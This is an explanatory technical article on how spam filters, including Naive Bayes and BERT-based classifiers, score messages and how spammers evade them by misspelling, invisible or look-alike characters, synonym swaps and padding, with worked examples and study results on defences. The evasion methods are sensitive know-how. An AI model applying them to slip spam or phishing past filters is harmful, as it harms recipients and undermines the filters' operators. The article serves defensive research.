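# Simulating Spammers Who Change Tactics After a Filter Is Defended

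## How spam filters read a message and how senders alter it

A spam filter is software that separates legitimate messages from spam, which is unsolicited messages such as advertising, scams and phishing (messages that imitate a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money). Email providers, companies and phone apps run these filters. Most filters consider who sent the message, where its links lead and what its text contains. The part that judges the text is called the content filter. Spammers have tried to evade it since at least the early 2000s, usually by changing the wording, because that takes little effort.

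To get past a spam filter, some senders misspell a suspicious word, while others replace it with a synonym or surround it with harmless text. If the filter's operator blocks one of these methods, the sender can give up or try another. A fixed collection of test messages simulates that switch poorly. How the filter processes text explains why a defence against one method can leave the others open.

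### From text to a score

A content filter splits the message into tokens, usually words, looks up how strongly each token points to spam, and compares the combined result with a threshold. The classic version is the Naive Bayes filter, which learns from messages that people have already labelled. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, give the usual formula for the spam probability of a single word *w*:

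$$P_{\text{spam}}(w)=\frac{n_{\text{spam}}(w)/n_{\text{spam}}}{n_{\text{spam}}(w)/n_{\text{spam}}+n_{\text{ham}}(w)/n_{\text{ham}}}$$

"Ham" means legitimate mail. The terms without *w* are the total numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and the terms with *w* are the numbers of those messages that contain the word.

Suppose a filter trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages receives the message "Claim your free prize today". The counts below are invented. Each word's ratio is its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, and its weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Using logarithms lets the filter add weights instead of multiplying ratios.

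| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 150 | 15 | 10 | 2.30 |
| your | 600 | 500 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| free | 300 | 60 | 5 | 1.61 |
| prize | 120 | 4 | 30 | 3.40 |
| today | 180 | 200 | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| collect | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0.00 |
| award | 40 | 20 | 2 | 0.69 |
| meeting | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Thursday | 20 | 80 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

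The formula gives "prize" a spam probability of 97%. The scores of the message's five words add up to about 7.4. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, that means the odds are 1,620 to 1 that the message is spam. If the operator blocks everything above a probability of 99%, the threshold is a score of 4.6, so the message goes to the spam folder.

The method is "naive" because it treats every word as separate evidence. It also ignores word order. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) describes this as the "bag of words" model. Real filters add refinements, particularly for rare words, but the toy filter here gives a weight of zero to any word missing from its training data.

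The word score is often only one part of a filter's decision. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, applies many rules to a message and adds up their points. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* gives 5.0 as the default threshold and calls it "quite aggressive". In the version that Karlberger and colleagues tested, the Bayesian component contributed between −2.599 and 3.5 points, so it could not mark a message as spam on its own. A single blacklisted link could add more than 10 points.

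BERT is a neural language model that Google released in 2018, and researchers often retrain it to detect spam. It splits an unfamiliar word into shorter fragments from its vocabulary and interprets each fragment using the surrounding text. If a sender misspells "prize", BERT can still use some familiar fragments and the rest of the sentence, while a filter that counts words no longer recognizes the word.

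In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained filters, including BERT and a support vector machine that uses word counts, on about 57,000 text messages. They then tested the filters on held-back spam, both unaltered and altered in several ways. The character-level attacks changed at most one character per suspicious word. The support vector machine caught 76.8% of the unaltered spam, but only 10.5% to 18.1% of the altered spam, depending on the alteration. BERT caught 99.0% of the unaltered spam and more than 94% after every visible alteration.

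Reading word fragments helps a filter only up to a point. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, attacked DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, by inserting random letters amounting to 30% of each targeted word's length. Its accuracy on a standard email collection fell from 97.3% to 63.7%, almost exactly the same drop as for a neural network that reads whole words. The two studies used different data and models, so they are only loosely comparable, but the proportion of inserted letters probably explains much of the gap between their results. At 30%, "localhost" turns into something like "loscahblhost", and it's doubtful that many recipients would keep reading.

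### Catch rate and false positive rate

A filter's catch rate is the share of spam it blocks, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it blocks. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. With a threshold of 8 instead of 4.6, the toy filter would let the prize message through, and with a threshold of 2 it would block more spam but also more ordinary mail. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* recommends a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than missed spam, since most people mind losing a real message far more than seeing an unwanted one.

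Commercial email filters now do extremely well at both catching spam and letting legitimate mail through. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) tested eleven products on live email for 16 days in May 2026, using 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones. Nine of the products caught more than 99.3% of the spam and blocked none of the ordinary legitimate messages. The free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught 68.0% of the spam and wrongly blocked 39 messages, a false positive rate of 3.31%. The test's overall score subtracts five times a weighted false positive rate from the catch rate, which brought Rspamd down to 51.6. Zero errors in 1,177 messages is still compatible with a true false positive rate of up to roughly 0.25%, which would matter to a company receiving a million emails a week.

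These products could also use the sender's internet address, so their results are weak evidence of how well they can identify spam by its wording. Salman and colleagues tested this more directly by sending text messages from a newly registered SIM card with no history. In their test, three phone apps caught 72.6% to 92.0% of the spam and wrongly flagged 4.1% to 13.0% of the legitimate messages.

Even with a small false positive rate, many of the messages a filter flags can be legitimate, because legitimate messages usually outnumber spam. Salman and colleagues work this out for a version of BERT with a catch rate of 98.66% and a false positive rate of 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, about one in seven of the messages it flags is legitimate. A defender can't simply lower the threshold for flagging whenever senders find a way past the filter, because that would flag more legitimate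 messages too.

### Four ways to alter the same message

To get "Claim your free prize today" delivered, its sender has to bring the score from 7.4 to below 4.6.

A character perturbation changes the letters inside a word, for example through a misspelling, an inserted space or a look-alike digit. If the sender writes "prizze", the tokeniser produces a word that is missing from the table, so the message loses the 3.4 points for "prize" and passes with 4.0. The reader still understands it, but it looks careless, which is a problem for anyone posing as a bank. The misspelling may also stop working, because hardly any legitimate sender writes "prizze". After a few copies enter the training data, it can count more heavily against the message than the correct word did. Wittel and Wu regarded this as a major advantage for filter builders, since most of what evasion produces occurs only in spam.

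An encoding-level perturbation changes a word's underlying character codes without changing how it looks. The sender might use a look-alike letter from another script or insert a character that has no width on the screen. The toy filter's look-up again fails, giving a score of 4.0, and the message stays almost as readable. However, the codes may be lost in transit, or a filter that inspects them may detect the message, since an English word with one Cyrillic letter in it is unusual in legitimate mail. Salman and colleagues tested delivery by sending ten messages per technique to an Android phone and an iPhone, over SMS and over RCS, its internet-based successor. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted the control characters that reverse the direction of text.

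Word substitution exploits the filter's weights rather than its tokeniser, by replacing high-scoring words with lower-scoring synonyms. Replacing "prize" with "award" gives a score of 4.7, just over the threshold, so one swap isn't enough. "Collect your free award today" scores 2.4 and passes. Every word in it is ordinary English and correctly spelled, so a filter has no damaged text to repair. However, synonyms seldom preserve the meaning exactly, and a brand name has no synonym.

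In a word insertion, the sender leaves the suspicious words in place and adds words typical of legitimate mail to change the total score. Adding "meeting Thursday" contributes 3.7 points toward legitimate, and the message passes with a total of 3.7. Visible padding looks odd to the reader, so some senders hide it, as campaigns still did in 2026. Long blocks of unrelated words are also a recognisable sign of spam. Neural filters are vulnerable to word insertion too. When Hotoğlu and colleagues added a sentence from legitimate mail to spam messages, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.2%.

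Changes that affect a filter in the same way form a perturbation family, so the boundaries between families depend partly on the filter. For a word-count filter, a misspelling and a look-alike letter from another script have practically the same effect, since both remove a word from the count. But the BERT filter of Salman and colleagues caught at least 94.1% of spam with visible alterations and only 41.3% of spam with letters from other scripts. This gap is a good reason to treat character and encoding-level perturbations as separate families.

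### Early attacks on statistical filters

More than twenty years ago, Wittel and Wu sorted these tricks into groups. They distinguished tokenisation attacks, which break up words with spaces or layout tricks, from obfuscation, which disguises the content through letter substitution or unusual encoding. They classed added text as a statistical attack, "weak" if the sender picks the additions at random and "strong" if the sender makes an educated guess about what the filter will treat as harmless. They didn't give word substitution its own group, but they suggested near the end of the paper that software might one day rewrite spam with less suspicious words.

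They also tested word insertion by adding between 10 and 400 words to a very short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each length and word source. SpamBayes, a statistical filter that has an "unsure" category between spam and legitimate mail, classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate when they contained 100 common English words. With 100 words from a dictionary, it classified none as legitimate and was unsure about 978. Training SpamBayes on the original message only reduced the 943 to 735. CRM114, another filter of the time, caught every version in both tests. The attack's success therefore depended on the recipient's filter, which a sender often can't know in advance.

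In 2007, Karlberger and colleagues tested word substitution. They reasoned that synonyms often have quite different spam probabilities, so a program could replace suspicious words while roughly preserving the message's meaning. This works only if filters in different places give high spam probabilities to the same words. Three spam archives provided some indirect support, since on average about 80 of the 100 most frequent words in one month's spam were also among the top 100 in another month.

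Their program took its word probabilities from a SpamAssassin filter they trained on about 18,000 spam and 12,000 legitimate messages. For every word above a set probability, it searched WordNet, a database of English synonyms, using other software to work out the word's grammatical role and likely sense. They ran the program on 100 spam messages from May 2007, after removing all headers except the subject line and undoing by hand any disguises already present. They then gave the resulting messages to SpamAssassin, another filter called DSPAM, and Gmail. The table shows how many of the 100 messages each filter missed.

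| Version of the messages | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Words above 60% replaced by the least suspicious synonym | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Same, plus look-alike characters in words above 95% that had no better synonym | 32 | 56 | 23 |
| Words above 60% replaced by a random synonym | 32 | 54 | 21 |
| Words above 80% replaced by the least suspicious synonym | 30 | 46 | 22 |

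DSPAM relied mostly on word statistics, and its misses more than doubled. SpamAssassin's misses barely increased, although its Bayesian component was clearly affected. The share of messages that component gave the maximum spam score fell from 30% to 2% in the version with look-alike characters, but other evidence, above all the blacklisted links, kept the total score over the threshold. The look-alike characters added surprisingly little, at most three messages in a hundred.

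The sample is small, so a difference of eight messages at Gmail is weak evidence. More importantly, nobody measured whether recipients would still have understood the messages or responded to them. The program changed "weight loss" to "weight passing", and its synonyms included "nexus" for "link" and "locomote" for "go". At the 60% setting, it found no synonym for 23% of the words it tried to replace. The researchers had also switched off SpamAssassin's learning, so the table shows results before the filter could adapt to the changes. They expected a filter that kept learning to recognize a synonym if the sender always used the same one, so they also tried random choices.

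### Text normalisation and adversarial training

Text normalisation means restoring altered characters to a standard form before the filter reads the message. A normaliser can delete invisible characters, map look-alike letters back to plain ones and repair some misspellings. In the example, it turns both "prizze" and the mixed-script "prize" back into "prize", and the score returns to 7.4. It doesn't change "Collect your free award today", which still scores 2.4. It can also make mistakes, because a "1" may stand for an "i", an "l" or the number one, and many legitimate messages mix scripts. Hotoğlu and colleagues use a cruder method, deleting all numbers in preprocessing, which would turn "pr1ze" into "prze" instead of restoring "prize". Another approach is to build the tolerance into the model. Google (2023) replaced the component that converts text into numbers in Gmail's spam classifier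 with RETVec, a character-based encoder designed to withstand manipulated text without this clean-up. The detection rate rose by 38% over the baseline and the false positive rate fell by 19.4%. Both are relative changes, and Google did not break them down by type of manipulation.

Adversarial training teaches a filter to catch altered spam by retraining it on examples, and leaves the message itself unchanged. Salman and colleagues took 10% of the spam in their training data, generated altered versions with each of their attacks, added these to the original data and retrained BERT. Its catch rate on spam with letters from other scripts rose from 41.3% to 99.5%. Such training protects only partly against kinds of change missing from the added examples. Retraining also raised the false positive rate from 0.30% to 0.82%, though the researchers call the increase in errors marginal. Among the 5,000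 legitimate messages in the test, the filter wrongly blocked about 41 instead of 15.

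## Fixed, adaptive and switching attackers

Salman and colleagues chose the kinds of alteration their retrained BERT would face before they tested it. A spammer whose misspelled messages no longer get through can try other kinds. Their next move depends on what they know about the filter, what another attempt costs and whether the operator keeps changing the filter. Security researchers use "adaptive" for several of these situations.

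### Five cases

The simplest test uses a fixed list of altered messages. Someone misspells or pads a collection of spam once, and every filter is then tested on that same collection. It is a static benchmark if its attacks are older than the defence being tested. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they allow direct comparison between filters. Salman and colleagues made their test harder by keeping some families of alteration out of the training data. These held-out attacks are new to the filter, but nobody designed them with that filter in mind.

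Other tests search for an edit to each message that will get it past the filter. Hotoğlu and colleagues treated the filter as a black box, so they could submit messages and see the results but not inspect how it worked. Their attacks rank a message's words by their likely influence on the filter's decision and alter the highest-ranked ones. The altered words differ from message to message, but an attack that inserts letters keeps inserting letters whatever the filter does.

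*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has fully specified the defence, and that may use everything known about it. Against a spelling normaliser, such an attacker would look for misspellings that it repairs wrongly, or for a change that it doesn't touch. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) insists on testing with adaptive attacks because researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may withstand them even if nobody has seriously tried to break it. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), which studies what a language model's tokeniser reveals about its training data, gives an example from outside spam. One defence cut the attacker's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but attackers who adjusted to the defence reached 0.694.

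A switching attacker may know much less. They move to another perturbation family when a defence makes the current one unprofitable, and their only clue may be that misspelled messages no longer bring in sales. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack "adapted" if its designer built it around a known defence, and "self-adaptive" if it also adjusts to the system's responses. In those terms, a switching attacker is self-adaptive and changes the perturbation family. The attacks in the paper's experiments, on image classifiers, mainly adjusted numerical settings such as step sizes.

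Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), describes a flood of spam in April 2003 for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", which soon died away. In one archive, words typical of the "Nigerian money" scam surged in a single week of 2002, and the word "christmas" surged late in the year. Changes like these can lower a filter's catch rate because its word counts go out of date.

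Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish this from what they call adversarial drift, in which only the malicious messages change, and the change depends on the filter in use and is meant to defeat it. Identifying adversarial drift therefore requires records of both the filter and the spam.

### The evasion problem

Researchers usually describe a single act of evasion as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the message the spammer would ideally send, *x'* an altered version and *g* the filter, which gives +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, state the standard form:

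$$\min_{x'}\; c(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x')=-1$$

The cost *c* is what the spammer loses by sending *x'* instead of *x*, for instance because fewer recipients understand or trust *x'*. Without this cost, the spammer could trivially get past the filter by sending something harmless and unrelated, such as a weather report.

In the earlier example, "Claim your free prize today" scores 7.4 against a threshold of 4.6, so the sender has to remove 2.8 points. Suppose that misspelling, replacing or adding a word takes one unit of effort. Misspelling "prize" removes 3.4 points, which is enough. If the operator then installs a normaliser that repairs the misspelling, no single change is enough, but the sender can replace both "claim" and "prize", or add "meeting" and "Thursday", for two units. The normaliser has doubled the effort needed and moved the easiest solution into another family,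 but the message still gets through if delivery is worth more than two units to the sender.

The standard problem covers one filter and one decision. A switching attacker faces a series of filters *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, and decides again in each round. Let *k*ₜ be the family the attacker uses in round *t*, *x'*ₜ the message they send and *r*ₜ the response, such as "delivered" or "blocked". Before round *t*, the attacker has this history:

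$$h_t=(k_1,x'_1,r_1,\ldots,k_{t-1},x'_{t-1},r_{t-1})$$

A policy π gives the probability of choosing each family after each possible history, written π(*k*ₜ | *h*ₜ). Within the chosen family, the attacker still looks for a cheap edit. If a delivered message is worth *V* and every attempt costs *q*, a profit-seeking attacker wants the policy that maximises expected profit over *T* rounds:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V\cdot \mathbf{1}[g_t(x'_t)=-1]-c(x,x'_t)-q\Big)\right]$$

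The term in bold is 1 if the message gets through and 0 otherwise. If an attacker searches for edits within one family, its policy π always picks the same *k*. A switching attacker changes *k* based on the responses. Simulators can implement π with anything from a simple rule to reinforcement learning.

### Classification as a game

In the evasion problem, the filter is fixed. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) lets the defender respond. In its game, the spammer loses utility for each change and gains a fixed amount when a spam message gets through. The defender gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, especially blocking legitimate mail.

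The defender starts with an ordinary Naive Bayes filter. The spammer then looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings a message's score down to the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, since each possible change has a cost and removes some number of points from the score. The exact problem is computationally hard in general, but rounding the scores makes it manageable. If the camouflage costs more than delivery is worth, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

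The defender's reply uses the same calculation in reverse. For each incoming message *x'*, the new filter estimates how likely it is that a spammer would have produced it:

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

Here *A*(*x*) is what the spammer would turn *x* into. Suppose "Claim your free prize today meeting Thursday" arrives, with a harmless-looking score of 3.7. If the spammer can only add words, and "meeting" and "Thursday" are the only useful ones, adding both is the smallest change that disguises the original prize message. The filter therefore adds the probability of the original to the spam side.

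Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer and the defender both know all the costs and gains, as well as the original filter's word probabilities. The spammer believes that the defender hasn't noticed the attack, while the defender believes that the spammer always finds the best camouflage. They also assume that the original training data contain no manipulated messages. They admit that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, but think that each side could make a rough guess.

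They tested the game on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Delivery was worth 20 units to the spammer. Each added word or synonym deducted one unit and each added character a tenth of a unit, so the spammer could use up to 20 added words, 20 synonyms or 200 added characters before losing the full value of delivery. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter missed when the defender's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for missing spam.

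| Spammer's options | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates these options |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, but anticipating the attack restored all of the lost performance. Attacks that used synonyms were harder to counter. The anticipating filters wrongly blocked at most one legitimate message, while the ordinary filter blocked two.

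These figures are impressive, but in every row the filter faced exactly the attack it anticipated. Dalvi and colleagues did not test a spammer who switches from adding words to replacing them, in which case the defender would sum over the wrong set of original messages.

They let the word-adding game continue for several rounds, with the spammer learning a new approximation of the filter each time. The game never settled, and the defender's results alternated between two levels. The spammer adds the words that look most legitimate, so those words soon fill the spam and the retrained filter no longer treats them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then drops them from the spam, so the next retraining makes them look legitimate again. The spammer is changing tactics in response to a defence, but only within word insertion, without switching to another family of attacks.

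Dalvi and colleagues also explain that ordinary methods for coping with changing data don't solve the problem, because they don't allow the change to depend on the filter.

### Learning from test messages

Real spammers rarely know a filter's word weights, so *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) assumes an attacker who knows less. This attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can send test messages to an account behind the filter to see which ones arrive. The attacker tries to find a message that gets through with few changes to the blocked one, which may take far less information than reconstructing the whole filter.

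Lowd and Meek measure cost by comparing the altered message with the ideal one, feature by feature:

$$c(x,x')=\sum_i a_i\,|x'_i-x_i|$$

For a filter that only checks whether a word is present, each *x*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* appears and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *a*ᵢ measures how much the spammer minds changing that word. A spammer would presumably mind removing the product's name more than removing "today".

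Their method for such filters starts from the accepted message, which differs from the ideal spam in many words. The attacker undoes one difference at a time and keeps the result whenever the filter still accepts it. The attacker then tries to replace two remaining differences with a single new one, and continues until nothing shortens the list. Lowd and Meek prove that, for filters that add up word weights and when all changes count equally, the result has at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages grows at most polynomially with the size of the vocabulary. An attacker can therefore find a good evasion without fully understanding the filter. Even determining whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

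They tried the method on a Naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently. Both were trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. With 1,000 common English words to choose from, the median attack needed 34 changes and about 25,000 test messages against Naive Bayes, and 12 changes and about 10,000 messages against maximum entropy. The attacks usually used close to the fewest changes possible, and never more than 1.5 times that number. These figures exclude the 16.3% of Naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that affected the verdict.

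Sending 25,000 test messages to get one spam message through is hardly practical, but Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze, not to use few messages, and a spammer can reuse what they learn. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a second paper by the same researchers, measures the value of feedback more directly by looking for lists of words that work on many messages. An attacker without feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer from a well-chosen list, while an attacker who could send test messages needed only 30. For the attacker without feedback, words from Reuters news articles were the best choice against Naive Bayes, at 112 words, and the worst against maximum entropy, at 735. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used them.

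Both papers mainly study a filter that stays the same while the attacker learns. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining worked well against added words, especially when they gave recent examples extra weight. They left open whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful later.

### Swapping equivalent words

The cost formula in *Adversarial Learning* treats a synonym as an expensive change. Replacing "prize" with "award" removes one word and adds another, so it costs two units if every *a*ᵢ is 1, even though the reader barely notices. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), correct this by giving each word *i* a class *F*ᵢ of acceptable substitutes. These can be synonyms or versions with a few different letters. Their cost is:

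$$c(x,x')=\sum_i \min_{j\in F_i,\;x'_j\neq x_j} a_i\,|x'_j-x_i|$$

For each word, the formula takes the smallest difference left by any member of its class that the spammer has added or removed. If the spammer replaces "prize" with "award", the difference is zero for both words, so the swap has a cost of zero. Deleting "prize" without a substitute still has a cost of one unit. Ke and colleagues later used both cost formulas to score human subjects who tried to evade a filter.

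Developers often build filters that use only the most informative words, because a filter with too many can fit chance patterns in its training data. This is riskier when spammers can easily swap words, since every word left out is a potential substitute that the filter will ignore. Li and Vorobeychik varied the number of words from 5 to 1,000 in filters trained on the Enron email collection. For all four types of filter they tried, the number of words that gave the lowest error tended to be higher with an attacker than without one. The substitutes in this experiment were versions of a word with up to two letters changed, so the results are better evidence about misspellings than about synonyms.

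They proposed two defences. One merges each class of substitutable words into a single feature, so that "prize" and its substitutes count as the same word. This often worked very well on the Enron messages but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The other is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to the filter's weights first, taking into account how each of many simulated spammers would respond. The resulting filter had lower error than the alternatives in every case they evaluated, and it used more words as the spammers became stronger.

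The spammers in these tests could make only 5 or 10 queries, because Li and Vorobeychik reasoned that each query might be a real batch of email. If the best evasion was still too costly once the queries ran out, the spammer sent the original message. A class can contain both misspellings and synonyms, so the model can represent a choice between them. But the filter stays fixed while the spammer searches, so the model has no later round in which the spammer responds to a new defence.

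### When the order of attempts matters

If the filter never changes and attempts are unlimited, a switching attacker has no advantage over one who tries everything. The tester can try every attack family and combination of families on each message and keep whichever version gets through. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* similarly recommends running many attacks and averaging over the best one for each input.

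Letting the sender use every family on each message gives a lower catch rate than testing each family separately and reporting the worst result, unless one family is the best choice for every message. Suppose a filter faces 100 spam messages. Misspellings get ten of them through, and synonyms get a different ten through. The catch rate is 90% against either family alone, but 80% against a sender who can use both. The order in which the sender tries them doesn't matter, and no policy for choosing between them can push the catch rate below 80%.

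The order in which a sender tries tactics matters when each attempt costs money. Suppose misspellings work on 50% of messages and synonyms on 30%, independently of each other. A sender who tries the second tactic only when the first fails will get 65% of messages through in either order, but will average 1.5 attempts per message when starting with misspellings and 1.7 when starting with synonyms. A sender who can afford only one attempt per message will get 50% through with misspellings or 30% with synonyms.

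For a single message, the sender could decide in advance the best order in which to try tactics, because they stop at the first success and every later choice therefore follows only failures. The responses are more informative when the sender also uses them to choose tactics for the next message. If five misspelled messages have failed, the operator has probably installed a normaliser, so a sixth misspelling is unlikely to work.

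Noisy feedback makes a sender's past results harder to interpret. Suppose the filter reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, and the sender initially gives a misspelling a 50% chance of working. After one block, there is still a 10% chance that the misspelling works and was blocked by noise. After a second block, the chance is about 1%. A sender who gives up too early may abandon a method that works, but retrying one that doesn't uses up attempts. When Ke and colleagues added this amount of noise to a filter, it blocked 82% of human subjects' submissions, compared with 77% without noise.

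Noise also undermines the method of trying everything and keeping the best. A message that the filter blocks 90% of the time has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. A tester who keeps the best result would then record a successful evasion, but a spammer who sent the same text to a million people would still have about 90% of the messages blocked.

The case for simulating the order of moves is clearest when the defender updates the filter. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that a fixed defence gives the attacker a problem whose rules stay the same while they learn. Once the defence adapts too, the two sides take turns, and each move changes what the other side faces. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) simulates a phishing contest of this kind, in which an attacker keeps revising strategies and victims periodically receive new information about them.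 The victims' likelihood of visiting the phishing site fell sharply after their first update and again around the seventeenth cycle, with recoveries in between. The defenders in this simulation are people rather than filters, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't estimate how much a spam filter's catch rate would vary.

The order of attacks alone can change how often a spammer gets through. Suppose a filter learns only from the previous round and blocks whichever family it saw there. A spammer who alternates between misspellings and synonyms for four rounds gets through every time. One who uses misspellings twice and then synonyms twice gets through only in the first and third rounds. Both use each family twice, so a test set built from either spammer's messages would have the same mix of attacks. If the filter instead kept every defence permanently, both spammers would get through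 twice. A normaliser stays in place once installed, but word weights learned from recent mail can fade, so a spammer facing a regularly retrained filter has more reason to return to an old trick.

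## Whether a defence against one kind of change protects against others

Spammers have a reason to switch tricks only if the defence that stopped their old one leaves another that still works. Text normalisation nearly always leaves one. Adversarial training can protect against alterations that weren't in the training data, but the amount of protection varies a lot.

### Why a spelling corrector ignores synonyms

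*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) presents a phishing filter that cleans each email before classifying it. The cleaning step replaces links with a standard label and deletes numbers, special characters and very common words. It also splits words that run together and corrects spelling. In the paper's worked example, "settlment" becomes "settlement" and "apayment" becomes "a payment".

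A typical corrector looks each word up in a dictionary and leaves it unchanged if it is there. Otherwise, the corrector looks for dictionary words within a small number of letter edits, at most two in the filter of Kulal and colleagues, and substitutes the most likely one. It changes "prizze" to "prize", which is one edit away, but leaves "award" unchanged because that word is in the dictionary. A normaliser for look-alike letters also leaves "award" unchanged, since it works from a table of characters and "award" contains only ordinary ones.

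*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019) also notes that spelling correction can block swapped and inserted letters but not word changes that cause no spelling error. A more sophisticated corrector has the same limit. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) puts a trained word-recognition model in front of the classifier, but that model's task is still to recover the original word from a misspelling.

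A defender can normalise synonyms as well. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) places a synonym encoder in front of the classifier, so that "prize" and "award" can be encoded the same way. This defence misses misspellings such as "prizze", which isn't a synonym of anything. Running a spelling corrector before the synonym encoder would cover both kinds of change, but the filter would lose any information in the sender's choice of word. That may be why merging substitutable words worked well for Li and Vorobeychik on one email collection and poorly on another.

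Salman and colleagues' tests of phone apps show how much a spammer could gain by switching tactics. The table gives the percentage of spam each app caught.

| Alteration | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 78.5 | 79.3 |
| Space inside a word | 47.3 | 51.4 | 54.8 |
| Inserted letter | 62.7 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Deleted letter | 59.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Swapped letters | 64.7 | 63.2 | 69.7 |
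| Look-alike digit or symbol | 66.2 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| Word substitution | 72.5 | 68.6 | 72.2 |
| Invisible characters | 42.6 | 45.2 | 46.3 |
| Letters from other scripts | 41.2 | 42.7 | 40.4 |

Spam altered with letters from other scripts got past Mezo 58.8% of the time. Suppose Mezo's developer added a perfect normaliser that undid every change to letters and character codes. Those messages would then get through only as often as unaltered spam, which was 10.4% of the time. But a spammer who switched to word substitution would still get 27.5% through. A test that used only the alterations the normaliser undoes would show the spammer's success falling by more than four-fifths, when it had fallen by about half.

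Salman and colleagues also tested three online spam-detection services, but their tables give results only for unaltered messages. These services are designed for email or general text and did badly on SMS. Two caught 14.6% and 31.3% of the spam. The third caught 83.4% but also flagged 65.0% of the legitimate messages.

### What a filter can learn from altered spam

Suppose an operator retrains BERT on spam containing "prizze" until it classifies such messages as spam. The model may learn only that the fragments it splits "prizze" into indicate spam, in which case "prrize" could still get through. It may learn that broken-up words in general indicate spam, which would cover most misspellings but not a synonym such as "award". Or it may come to rely more on the rest of the message, such as "claim", "free" and the link, which would help however the sender altered "prize".

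Testing a filter only on the kinds of alteration it was trained to resist can't show whether the defence protects against other kinds. *Every Character Counts* (Chiper and Ionescu, 2025) examines models that read phishing emails letter by letter. The researchers swapped, replaced, deleted and inserted letters in 40% of the phishing emails in the training data, then tested the retrained models on the same four kinds of edit. The training substantially improved the models' resistance to these edits, but showing whether they would also resist synonyms or Cyrillic letters would require a test on attacks left out of the training.

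### Training BERT on two attacks out of nine

Salman and colleagues ran such an experiment on 67,018 text messages from 2012 to 2024, 26,181 of them spam. (They also give the total as 67,010, but their counts of spam and legitimate messages add up to 67,018.) They set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages for testing and trained on the rest.

The researchers used nine attacks, six visible to the reader and three that change character codes. The visible attacks could alter only the 500 most frequent spam keywords and had to leave links, email addresses and phone numbers intact. For the held-out test, the researchers repeated their adversarial training of BERT but altered the added spam with just two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters. The table shows the percentage of spam caught by this model, the original BERT and the version trained on all the attacks.

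| Alteration | Original BERT | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Inserted letter (in both trainings) | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Invisible characters (in both trainings) | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Space inside a word | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Deleted letter | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| Swapped letters | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
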